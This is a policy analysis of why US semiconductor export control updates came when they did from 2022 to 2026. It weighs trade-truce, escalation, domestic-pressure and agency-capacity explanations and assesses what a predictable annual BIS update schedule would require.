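BIS issued its second rule tightening chip controls 375 days after the first, and its third 412 days after that. The foundry rule followed quickly in January 2025, but the remote-access rule came about 22 months later. During those 22 months, the government tightened controls by letter three times and issued the Affiliates Rule, but none of these actions changed the chip limits that every exporter must follow.

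The rules issued from 2022 through January 2025 to tighten export controls were all still in the regulations a year later, although the Trump administration refused to enforce one of them. The government issued three more tightening measures between April and September 2025, and reversed or suspended each within a hundred days.

### Four explanations

- **Escalation blocks updates.** China can respond to a new control by withholding rare earths, so Washington holds back when relations are bad. If so, updates should come in calm periods and stop during tariff fights.
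- **Truces block updates.** Neither government wants to break a deal. Updates should stop when a truce begins and resume if it collapses.
- **Domestic pressure decides.** Congress, scandals and company lobbying determine what comes out and when. Updates should follow events in Washington, whatever is happening with China.
- **Agency capacity and allied talks decide.** Staff, other departments and foreign governments set the pace. Delays should look much the same in good and bad periods for trade.

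### The tariff war of 2025

Fear of retaliation did not stop updates in the spring of 2025. The US government restricted the H20 chip five days after China began licensing rare-earth exports, and it restricted chip-design software in late May, while US officials were complaining about slow rare-earth licenses. Officials already in a trade fight may feel they have little to lose from one more measure, and they may want restrictions they can trade away in negotiations.

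China's retaliation through its control of minerals had not deterred Washington from imposing export restrictions, but it seems to have helped get them removed a few weeks later, when the administration withdrew the software letters and agreed to allow H20 sales again during the talks.

The trade dispute may also be one reason officials impose controls by letter. They can withdraw a letter without publishing anything or explaining why a security finding no longer holds, which is convenient for an administration that expects to bargain. But letters are also faster to issue, and the Biden administration used them in 2022 when no such bargaining was under way.

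Additions to the Entity List give the escalation argument more support. The law firm Fredrikson reports that BIS added 80 organizations on March 26, 2025, including 54 from China. BIS added no more until September 12, according to Kharon. That break of more than five months began a week before Trump announced his tariffs on most of the world. But it also covered the talks in Geneva and London, so officials could have been protecting the negotiations rather than avoiding further conflict.

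### Listings since the truce

The table counts Chinese additions to the Entity List under the second Trump administration.

| Quarter | Chinese organizations added | Date |
|---|---|---|
| January 20 – March 2025 | 54 | March 26 |
| April – June 2025 | 0 | |
| July – September 2025 | 23 | September 12 |
| October – December 2025 | 16 | October 8, three weeks before the Busan summit |
| January – March 2026 | 0 | |
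| April – June 2026 | 0, up to June 26 | |
| July – September 2026 | No published count | |

The September figure comes from the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Additions and Revisions to the Entity List*. In October, the Bureau's *Additions to the Entity List* (2025) added 19 entries under China, but three appear to be addresses rather than organizations.

For comparison, *Tightening the Noose on Export and Licensing Restrictions* (2024), a chart from the Japanese bank MUFG, counts 319 Chinese additions under Biden up to April 2024, or about 25 a quarter, and 306 in Trump's first term, or about 19 a quarter. BIS adds companies in batches, so a single quarter without additions means little. But *Entity List Additions Cool to Their Slowest Pace Since 2008* (Koren and Spicher, 2026) found that BIS made additions every 35 days on average from 2018 to 2024. BIS made no additions between October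 8, 2025 and June 26, 2026, when that pace would have produced about seven rounds.

Reuters' *US holds off blacklisting China's DeepSeek, more than 100 firms* cites two people who said an interagency committee had approved listing the AI developer DeepSeek, the memory maker CXMT and more than 100 other companies in 2025, but that Commerce had not published the listings. One source said at least 75 of those approved were Chinese organizations working on advanced chips, chip-making tools or AI models. Several people told Reuters that Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, had avoided listing Chinese companies since late 2025 for fear of raising tensions. BIS did not directly answer questions about the delay.

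These accounts are the best evidence that the truce held back controls, because the committee had finished its work and BIS needed only a short rule to publish the names. Beijing also saw the benefit. *US reportedly moves to hold off blacklisting DeepSeek* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, quotes the view that holding off would be "a positive signal" for relations.

But a truce with China would not fully explain the break, because BIS stopped adding companies from any country. Its September 2025 round had included firms in Turkey, India and the United Arab Emirates, some of which it linked to Russia's military or to Iran. The truce gave BIS no obvious reason to spare firms like these. Officials may have postponed whole rounds because Chinese suppliers appear in the same networks, or BIS may have had trouble issuing anything.

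Other departments acted against Chinese companies during the same months. In June 2026, the Pentagon updated its list of companies it links to the Chinese military to 188 entities, including Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu (Jamison, 2026, *War Department Adds 188 Entities to Chinese Military Companies List*). About two weeks later, China banned exports of dual-use goods to ten American organizations, and its commerce ministry tied the ban to the Pentagon's list (Xinhua, 2026, *China adds 10 U.S. entities to export control list*). Two of the ten, MP Materials and USA Rare Earth, are part of the American effort to depend less on Chinese minerals.

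Kessler's reported fear of retaliation therefore had some basis. But China's response to the Pentagon was narrow, and the two governments extended their truce three months later. Adding a hundred companies to the Entity List would probably have drawn a stronger response, since it would have cut them off from American goods.

### Megaspeed

Trade relations changed little between October and November 2026, with the truce in force and the two presidents preparing to meet. Yet BIS released its remote-access rule on November 16 and a week later listed Megaspeed, the Singapore-based buyer of Nvidia chips, which BIS had been investigating since 2024. The big changes were domestic. Republicans had lost the midterm elections, and Jensen Huang had resigned from Nvidia over his ties to a former Megaspeed executive.

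Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) lists the seven companies in that round, all under Malaysia, Singapore or Thailand. BIS cited a "significant risk" that they would divert advanced chips but did not claim to have proved that any had done so. The round did some harm to Chinese interests, since one of the seven, Apex Enterprise Solutions, is reportedly a subsidiary of Alibaba, which denied that Apex had diverted restricted chips.

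Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Treasury, the Defense and State Departments and the US Trade Representative had supported the Megaspeed listing "for months", but that "Commerce has the pen" (Rogelberg, 2026, *Scott Bessent says Treasury wanted to blacklist Megaspeed 'for months'*). Bessent negotiates with China himself, and the Trade Representative manages part of the truce. If both found the listing acceptable, the truce did not rule it out.

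Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick seems to have judged the risk differently. In *Inside Bessent's Situation Room confrontation with Lutnick over China chip security*, Curi and Caputo (2026) cite sources who said Lutnick had spent a year "undoing" other officials' efforts against Megaspeed because he feared escalating the trade war. Trump then publicly defended him, saying Lutnick was just being careful not to upset China, according to *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026).

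Trump's remark matters because it is on the record and concerns a specific company. But he made it while defending a cabinet member under attack, and concern for China sounds better than concern for Nvidia's sales. Curi and Caputo mention a *New York Times* report that Kessler stopped an investigation into Megaspeed after Nvidia intervened. According to Rogelberg, the newspaper also reported that Lutnick objected to canceling an Oracle deal with Tencent because that would halt a shipment of 100,000 Nvidia chips, and that Kessler relayed his objections. An official would have left Megaspeed off the list whether he was protecting Nvidia or the truce.

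Domestic pressure explains the November dates better than trade relations do. In the week before the listing, Senator Pete Ricketts proposed a bill that would have given Commerce 30 days to decide on Megaspeed. But a small group in the administration was already working on the remote-access rule by late August, before the scandal, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Working on AI Rule to Curb China’s Remote Access*.

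Congressional pressure had also failed before. Members of both parties objected to selling the H20 and H200 to China, and the administration allowed the sales anyway. Pressure may have worked in November because the complaints coincided with an election defeat and named a company that the press was already investigating.

Companies have pushed in both directions, and at least one changed its position quickly. In October, Stan (2026) reported in *OpenAI goes quiet on China chip controls, in a win for Nvidia*, citing congressional aides and lobbyists, that OpenAI had stopped pushing for controls. By late November, OpenAI was among the AI developers supporting the three chip bills in Congress. Its lobbying seems to have followed the political mood in this case, so it is a weak explanation for the timing of the rule.

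### Staff, departments and allies

Slow drafting and talks with allies caused much of the delay before the tariff war. BIS missed its own target for the 2023 revision by about half a year, and negotiations with Japan and the Netherlands held up the December 2024 package. These delays happened without a trade truce or a rare-earth shortage, so the trade dispute does not necessarily explain every later delay.

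Capacity explains less of the delay in 2026, when more than 100 approved listings were waiting for publication, but it may still explain why BIS took so long to replace the Diffusion Rule. At least two BIS rules reached White House review in the first quarter of 2026, and neither is easy to interpret.

*Washington Pulls the Plug on Its Own AI Chip Export Blueprint* (2026) reports that Commerce withdrew the planned replacement for the Diffusion Rule on March 13, after 15 days, without giving a reason. It attributes the withdrawal to internal disagreements. That is plausible, but the administration was also preparing for Trump's visit to Beijing and may have withdrawn the replacement to avoid trouble before the trip.

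The White House received the other rule on March 19. Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Sends EAR Revision Final Rule to OMB* (2026) quotes the rule's entire official summary, one sentence stating that BIS "amends the Export Administration Regulations". That summary would fit a rule that tightened the controls, loosened them or corrected cross-references. Counting pending rules is therefore a poor way to measure whether trade talks are blocking updates, even when the White House publishes the rules' titles.

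### Controls as bargaining chips

Analysts disagree about how much trade policy has constrained BIS, and whether it should. Kevin Kurland, a former Commerce official, told Reuters that the missing listings showed trade policy "overshadowing the use of a critical national security tool". Philip Luck of CSIS compared the Entity List to whack-a-mole, in which the government has to keep hitting new targets because the companies keep changing.

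Shen Weizhong, a former Chinese diplomat, suggested that Beijing is less easily provoked than Kessler reportedly feared. In AsiaOne's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026), he said the Chinese see new American measures as "a natural part of the relationship". That would help explain why China did not end the truce over the remote-access rule.

But the same article reports that China is fulfilling its promises slowly and that rare-earth shipments remain far below their level before the trade war escalated. Shen said that China had learned to deliver step by step. Beijing can therefore retaliate against a new control by approving fewer mineral exports, without announcing a countermeasure. Retaliation of this kind would not appear in the "Chinese response" column of the first table.

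Another view is that Washington uses new restrictions to gain leverage before summits, which some experts criticized in the press before the Shenzhen meeting. If so, controls should appear shortly before talks and disappear afterward. The software letters and the Affiliates Rule fit this pattern, whatever officials intended. So does Trump's October 2025 threat to restrict critical software, which he never carried out. The rules of October 2023 and November 2026 fit poorly, because BIS issued both shortly before summits and withdrew neither.

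Scott Kennedy of CSIS thinks the two presidents may negotiate right up to the January deadline, and says both sides have shifted their focus from tariffs to export controls (Ganglani, 2026, *What's at stake for Trump and Xi in Shenzhen*). If he is right, the remote-access rule could still become part of a deal, and its first two months are too short a test of whether the talks will affect it.

Economists and political scientists call negotiating separate subjects together "issue linkage". Robert Tollison and Thomas Willett argued in 1979 that linkage can make an agreement possible when a deal on either subject alone would be too one-sided. The Busan deal worked this way, since neither government had much reason to suspend its new controls without getting something in return.

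Linkage also affects which controls governments issue. A control that can be exchanged for minerals is worth issuing even if it will not last, while one that officials want to keep becomes riskier to issue because the other side will ask for its removal. This would lead governments to issue more short-lived controls and fewer lasting ones, which is close to what happened in 2025. The escalation argument alone cannot explain why the government kept issuing controls, and it is hard to attribute their quick withdrawal to domestic pressure.

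The political scientist Daniel Drezner argued in *The Sanctions Paradox* (1999) that governments are quickest to use economic pressure against adversaries but get smaller concessions from them than from allies. He reasoned that adversaries expect further disputes and worry that conceding now will weaken them later. Since Busan, China has kept its April 2025 rare-earth licensing system for possible later use, which is consistent with this argument.

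### A small sample and one president

Twelve measures are too few for statistical tests, and some were stages of the same dispute, such as the H20 letter and the later H20 licenses. A decision can also have several causes. Talks with allies delayed the December 2024 package, but the election may have given officials a reason to finish it.

The list is also biased because it includes only measures that the government issued, not rules that officials prepared and then shelved. In 2003, Drezner described a similar problem with sanctions. A threat that succeeds may never become a sanction, so a list of imposed sanctions leaves out threats that worked. The public learned of the 100 unpublished listings only because people spoke to a reporter, at least five months after the committee had approved them. There may also be shelved updates to the chip limits that nobody has disclosed, or there may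 be none.

It is harder to separate the effect of the trade dispute from the effect of the change of president. The Biden administration issued every tightening measure through January 2025, and the Trump administration issued everything after that. Unlike Biden, Trump had a tariff truce to protect and faced a rare-earth cutoff, but he was also more willing to sell chips to China, and his advisers gave him commercial reasons to do so. He might have let Nvidia sell the H20 and H200 even if there had been no trade talks.

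Comparisons within Trump's term avoid part of this problem. Lutnick was Commerce Secretary both when BIS listed 54 Chinese organizations in one day and when it listed none for more than eight months. The longer break came with the truce rather than the tariff war, which supports the view that officials were protecting a deal. The break ended by November 2026, while the truce was still in force, after a scandal had made it politically damaging to leave Megaspeed off the list.

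## What a predictable schedule would require

Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo promised in 2023 to update the controls "at least annually," but she didn't name a month or the people who would do the work. Companies could rely on a schedule only if it specified both. BIS has lost many of the people who write its rules, and most of its new money is going to enforcement. The government would also need a way to tighten limits without setting off a rush to buy, and enough rare earths to keep a new control in place after China retaliates.

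### The tasks that would recur

BIS would start each year's work by measuring chips. Manufacturers' data sheets give most of what it needs for American products, so a few engineers could update those figures in weeks. A 2024 review that included memory bandwidth would have picked out Nvidia's H20 well before the government restricted it by letter in April 2025. Chinese chips take longer to assess because BIS also has to estimate how many of them Chinese factories can make.

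Evasion is harder to measure. Matt Borman, a former senior BIS official, said the agency could use more information about controlled goods leaving third countries, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Former Official* (2025). Smuggling investigations also provide information, but Political Wire's *Lutnick and Aides Impeded Probes Into Chip Smuggling* (2026) quotes a CBS News report that dozens of them virtually stopped in 2025. Investigators reportedly began taking cases to the FBI because Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and others were interfering. If cases stall, BIS learns less about the routes smugglers use, and its next rule is more likely to leave those routes open.

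BIS could use an existing process for the rest. ECRA already requires a regular interagency process to identify "emerging and foundational" technologies that need controls. GAO describes a steering committee for this work that includes the Defense, Energy and State Departments, and BIS must also give notice and take public comments. The same committee could review the chip limits every year without a new law.

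### A worked calendar

This calendar assumes that BIS publishes in October, the month of its first two chip rules.

| Month | Task | What happened in practice | Overran? |
|---|---|---|---|
| November | Correct errors in the new rule | 29 days for the January 2025 foundry rule, almost six months for the 2023 rules | Sometimes |
| December–January | Measure chips and evasion | Smuggling investigations stalled in 2025 | Yes |
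| January–February | Review comments on the current limits | BIS was still reviewing comments on the 2023 rules a year later | Yes |
| March–April | Draft the update | BIS called the 2023 update imminent from March; it came out in October | Yes |
| May–June | Get agreement between departments | More than 100 approved Entity List additions were unpublished in June 2026 | Yes |
| May–July | Consult allies | Talks helped delay a rule planned for August 2024 until December | Yes |
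| August | White House regulatory review | Seven days in 2023 | No |
| September | Notify Congress and prepare staff for questions | In 2022, an exporter found BIS unready to explain its rule | Unclear |
| October | Publish, then take comments | On time in 2023, six weeks late in 2024, no change to the chip limits since | Yes |

October would give a new administration time to appoint people and settle its priorities. Kessler took charge of BIS in March 2025, and that June the acting head of its rule-writing division said staff were only starting to get guidance from him, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Still Discussing Replacement for AI Diffusion, Seeing Lengthy Licensing Times* (2025). But October comes just before the autumn summits, and in both 2025 and 2026 it fell while the trade truce was under negotiation or awaiting its legal extension.

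An annual schedule cannot absorb delays of four to six months, so BIS would need a rule for when departments or allies cannot agree. It could publish whatever they have settled by October and explain why the other limits will not change for another year. In 2024, for example, it could have published the Entity List additions on time and held back the tool controls that Japan and the Netherlands were still discussing. This would have alerted Chinese factories to buy tools before the controls took effect, but press reports had already alerted them.

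BIS would still have to act between updates, since Nvidia needed only a month to start selling a redesigned chip in 2022. The agency could send a company a letter at once, then use the next October rule to extend the letter's requirement to the whole industry or withdraw it. Under that practice, the H20 letter would have lapsed or become a published limit on memory bandwidth within about six months.

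A predictable schedule would require more than a published target. According to Miller & Chevalier, BIS planned to formally rescind the AI Diffusion Rule by September 30, the end of fiscal 2026. It removed most of the rule 50 days after that date, and missing the target had no legal consequence.

### Staff and money

Congress gave BIS $235 million for fiscal 2026, $44 million more than the year before, according to *BIS Budget Request (FY2027)* (Torres, 2026). But *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*, an April 2026 Bloomberg article on TTNews, reports that the bureau's headcount had fallen by 101, or 19 percent, since 2024. That fits GAO's figures, which show 585 funded positions at the end of fiscal 2024, 52 of them vacant. BIS therefore had about 533 employees then and about 430 after the losses. It hoped to add 100 people by July 2026, mostly in enforcement.

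A unit called Export Administration writes the rules and decides on licenses. Its number of positions barely changed in eleven years, although its workload grew.

| | 2013 | 2023–2024 | 2025–2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export Administration positions | 217 | 218 | About 40 employees had left by April 2026 |
| Enforcement positions | 171 | 247 | 299, with 669 requested for 2027 |
| License applications processed | 24,782 | 37,943 (fiscal 2023) | About 30,500 (2025) |
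| Average processing time | No comparable figure | 38 days (fiscal 2023), 60 days (2024) | 62 days (2025) |

TTNews found that ten of the unit's twelve most senior posts changed hands after the start of 2025, and the director responsible for semiconductor licensing was among those who left. Some senior officials were doing two jobs. Funding can't quickly replace that experience, because an engineer who knows chips still has to learn how the EAR's definitions fit together.

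Critics of the current leadership often compare the average review time of 62 days in 2025 with 38 days in 2023. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Annual Report to Congress* compares it with 60 days in 2024 and notes that a 43-day government shutdown slowed reviews. If the figures are comparable, most of the increase came before Trump returned to office.

But the official average covers only applications that BIS has finished, so an application that has waited two years does not affect it until officials decide the case. In CSIS's *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process*, 56 percent of respondents reported average reviews of more than 180 days, twice the legal benchmark of 90. Zheng's survey for the US-China Business Council, *Stagnated American export licensing regime eroding competitiveness with China* (2026), found that 31 percent of companies had licenses pending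 for one to two years. Each survey had only 31 respondents, and companies with complaints are more likely to answer, but the results are still good evidence of a backlog that the official average leaves out.

Tighter controls usually lead to more license applications. Officials who already have a backlog therefore have a practical reason to delay the next update.

The administration has asked Congress for $450 million and 1,077 positions for fiscal 2027. Kessler told a House committee in *FY27 BIS Budget* (2026) that this would raise enforcement funding from $122 million to $301 million. Export Administration would get $11.7 million for 38 engineers and technical experts, mainly to support enforcement cases. Sheppard Mullin's *More Guards, No Guides* (2026) notes that the request does not mention the license backlog.

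A team of ten for a yearly chip review would cost about $3.1 million a year, only 1.3 percent of the 2026 budget, based on the budget request's average of about $310,000 per technical position. The team size is a guess, because BIS has not made a bureau-wide workforce plan since 2016, according to GAO. The Commerce Department agreed in 2025 that it should make one.

### Outside advice

BIS has also reduced its contact with people who could check its numbers. It developed TPP in 2023 with one of its technical advisory committees. According to Zheng, it has reportedly stopped most contact with five of the six committees since 2025, and half of the respondents to a question about procedures named the lack of meetings as a problem. BIS also postponed its annual conference, where exporters could ask officials about the rules.

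William Reinsch, who once ran BIS, argues in CSIS's *Management Matters* that limiting contact with companies guarantees the agency will be "behind the curve" on technology. Companies have an interest in loose limits, so BIS should not simply accept their figures. But it can check claims about die area or memory speed, and it will make more mistakes if it never hears them. *Bipartisan Senate Bill Would Reform Bureau of Industry & Security* (Bennet, 2026) describes a proposal that includes technical advisory committees.

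The US would also have to rebuild its capacity to consult allies. The BIS office that handles export control policy with allies had no staff in April 2026, several people told Bloomberg. Reinsch writes that the administration announced it would stop attending Wassenaar meetings and would not implement the group's decisions. BIS says it is instead getting commitments on export controls through bilateral trade agreements. That could work with some governments, but it makes consultation depend on tariff negotiations, and BIS acknowledges that gaps remain on chip-making tools.

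### Who writes the rules

A predictable schedule would require someone to be responsible for meeting it, and responsibility for the chip rules has shifted since 2025. The National Security Council used to help drive export control policy, but the administration cut it so deeply that it lost much of its technical expertise, according to The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025). A former official compared the result to building "a nonproliferation regime with no physicists". The council and the Treasury Department nevertheless wrote the rule on remote access in November 2026.

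Licensing decisions at the Commerce Department moved to more senior officials. Several people told Bloomberg that Kessler insisted on being able to veto nearly every license and that Lutnick often demanded the final word. A person familiar with BIS's operations denied the account of Lutnick's role and said that tighter control had not caused a backlog.

BIS also issued fewer rules. Its annual report lists nine documents published in the *Federal Register* between January 20 and September 30, 2025, with none between April 25 and September 2. In a July 2026 letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), Elizabeth Warren counted four so far that year, the fewest in 24 years. Timura and Toussaint (2026), in *Opportunities Amid The Challenges Of Trump's BIS Shake-Up*, noted a preference for shorter, less technical rules. The 132-page remote-access rule was an exception.

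Commerce can also skip review by other departments when it acts by letter. In June 2026, Lutnick sent the AI developer Anthropic a letter that temporarily put export controls on its most powerful models. Kessler later said the letter had not gone through interagency review and did not need to, according to S&P Global (2026). Skipping review is useful in an emergency, but doing so routinely would leave companies guessing which department's view will prevail next time.

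One official should therefore be responsible for the October date, with a second date in June when the White House settles any remaining disagreement. BIS can draft the updates, but it cannot make the Defense Department agree or the president's trade negotiators wait.

### How to give notice without causing a rush to buy

Companies want time to read a new rule, check their customers and change their contracts. Buyers can use the same time to stock up, as Chinese companies reportedly did with high-bandwidth memory in 2024. The extra supply they can get depends on the length of the notice and how far they can increase their orders:

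Extra supply = (monthly purchases during notice − normal monthly purchases) × months of notice

Suppose a Chinese company normally buys 10,000 chips a month and can double its orders. With three months' notice, it can buy an extra 30,000, enough to delay the effect of the new limit by three months, or a quarter of the year if BIS updates the limit annually. With two weeks' notice, it can buy about 5,000 extra. The real number depends on whether the chipmaker can increase production, so notice does less harm when chips are scarce.

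| Remedy | What it achieves | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| The rule takes effect on publication | Buyers cannot react to the exact limit | Companies have no time to prepare, and errors take effect too |
| Temporary license requirement during the review | Officials can stop a rush before the rule is final | Lawful sales wait, and licensing staff get more work |
| BIS announces the date but not the content | Companies can set aside staff and add contract clauses | Buyers may stock up on anything near the current limits |

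A temporary license requirement would be the most effective of these options against stockpiling, and BIS can already impose one by letter. But the current backlog would make it very disruptive. If the review lasted 60 days and an average application took 62, the requirement would in practice be a temporary ban on exports.

The closest example is the pause in license processing that the new administration ordered in early 2025 while it reviewed policy. Export Compliance Daily's *Export Control Agencies Still Issuing Subpoenas Despite Employee Departures, Lawyer Says* (2025) reports that BIS lifted and reinstated the pause several times. In Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Bombarded With Questions Export Licensing Backlog Amid Policy Review* (2025), Kevin Wolf, a former senior BIS official, warned that exporters would lose sales because customers "just want their widget" and will buy a foreign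 one. His argument is weaker for Nvidia's best chips, which have few substitutes, than for ordinary components. Any temporary requirement should cover only a short list of products and expire on a fixed date, so that a late review does not become an unannounced ban.

Announcing only the date reveals less than it seems to, because buyers already follow the press. An annual date could still make matters worse if buyers came to expect tightening every October. They would be less sure of tightening if BIS sometimes left the limits unchanged or loosened them.

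For AI chips, the best compromise is probably to announce the date of an update, keep the new limit confidential until then, and apply the license requirement as soon as the rule is published. BIS could give companies another month or two for certifications, record-keeping and reports, and let goods already in transit arrive. That would reverse its approach of December 2024, when the grace period covered the memory control itself. When BIS loosens a limit, it can publish the number months ahead, as it did with the increases in the foundry rule's transistor limit.

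Tools need different treatment because a factory cannot get many more lithography machines in two weeks. But Chinese buyers greatly increased their orders when allied controls took many months to arrive, so it matters more for the allies to act on the same day than for Washington to act without warning.

### Would routine updates provoke less retaliation?

A routine update might give Beijing less reason to see a political message in its timing. If BIS published every October whatever the state of relations, Chinese officials could treat the rule as ordinary business and would not have to explain at home why they had failed to prevent it. The former diplomat Shen Weizhong said Beijing already sees new American measures as normal, but he did not say that a timetable would change its response.

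The counterargument to a predictable schedule is that Beijing objects to what the controls do. Chinese ministries attacked the remote-access rule because it interferes with business between Chinese and foreign companies, and it would do so whenever it was issued.

China's past reactions do not show whether advance warning softens its response. It had months of warning before both the October 2023 and December 2024 updates, yet it responded much more harshly to the second. Warning may even help Beijing retaliate by giving officials time to prepare.

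The Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies is a better test, because Congress requires the Pentagon to revise it every year. The June 2026 revision still led China to ban dual-use exports to ten American organizations, so a yearly schedule evidently does not prevent retaliation. China's response was narrow, perhaps because the list is routine, or perhaps because being listed does much less damage than losing access to American chips.

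To separate updates from trade talks, the president would have to tell negotiators that they could not make concessions on the chip limits. Drezner, however, quotes a Politico report that officials in 2026 were under orders not to "rock the boat" with China before Trump's trip to Beijing, and that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was one of two people enforcing those orders. Bessent helped negotiate the truce, so he may be well placed to judge what would endanger it, but giving a negotiator that role hardly separates updates from the talks.

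BIS is also part of the trade dispute because it runs the investigations that lead to Section 232 tariffs, which the president imposes on imports he considers a security threat. The 2027 budget request includes about $20 million for more of this work. Moving the tariff staff to another part of the Commerce Department would keep tariffs from competing with export controls for the attention of BIS's leadership, but it would not stop a president from trading one for the other.

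### Rare earths and other inputs

A schedule would not last if China could force Washington to abandon it by restricting exports of materials, as it did with rare-earth magnets in 2025. The United States would need enough of these materials to wait out a dispute.

A reserve equal to one year's use would have covered both recent disputes. China agreed to speed up rare-earth licenses about three months after it introduced them in April 2025, and its ban on gallium, germanium and antimony lasted eleven months. But the reserve would have to include the right products. A carmaker that needs finished magnets cannot use a stock of rare-earth oxide unless a factory outside China can turn it into metal and then into magnets. The reserve would also have to cover civilian industry, because a shutdown at a car plant puts as much pressure on a president as a shortage at a weapons factory.

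American rare-earth supply is growing from a low level. MP Materials runs the country's only large rare-earth mine, at Mountain Pass in California. Its ore contains mostly the lighter elements. Magnets that work at high temperatures also need heavier ones such as dysprosium, and China does almost all the refining of these. In July 2025, the company announced that the Defense Department would buy $400 million of its stock and guarantee it a minimum price for ten years. The company also planned to start up a second magnet factory in 2028. In June 2026, China included MP Materials in its ban on dual-use exports, which could make it harder for the company to get Chinese equipment and materials.

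The United States will therefore probably remain exposed through at least 2028. Manufacturers can stockpile during the truce, as Chinese companies have done with chips and tools, but Beijing can limit this by approving shipments slowly. More than a quarter of the companies that answered a question in Zheng's survey reported Chinese retaliation in their sector, including in rare-earth approvals. That is only a handful of companies, but it suggests that Beijing can apply pressure without announcing anything.

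BIS could still issue updates before the reserves exist, as it did in November, but with less assurance that the White House would stand by them.

### The case against a fixed schedule

Officials who have to publish something every October may tighten the rules out of habit. Leaving a limit unchanged can look like neglect, and departments that want stricter controls would have a regular chance to ask for them. In the computer reviews of 1999 to 2002, officials made the opposite mistake, repeatedly raising the limits on weak evidence. BIS could reduce the risk of habitual tightening by publishing its reasons each year and treating "no change" as a normal result. Reviewing whether old controls still work would also help, since 82 percent of companies in Zheng's survey said their pending licenses were for items that foreign suppliers also sold.

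A schedule could also make BIS less flexible. New chips, smuggling routes and wars can emerge at any time, and officials might put off an urgent problem until the October update. The government can avoid this by continuing to use letters between updates, but if it used them often, companies would be no better able to plan than they are now.

Some of the bargaining value of export controls comes from uncertainty. If Beijing does not know what Washington will restrict next, it may offer concessions to prevent new restrictions. But the same uncertainty gives foreign customers a reason to look for other suppliers, because they cannot tell whether unpredictability aimed at China might also affect them.

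The most serious objection to a fixed date is that it would become a bargaining deadline. BIS can now delay a rule without admitting it. If updates were due every October, China would know exactly when to seek a concession and could ask each summer that BIS publish nothing that year. A president who wanted a summit or a soybean deal could agree without any immediate downside. Congress and American companies would notice the missed update, which might discourage a president from agreeing.
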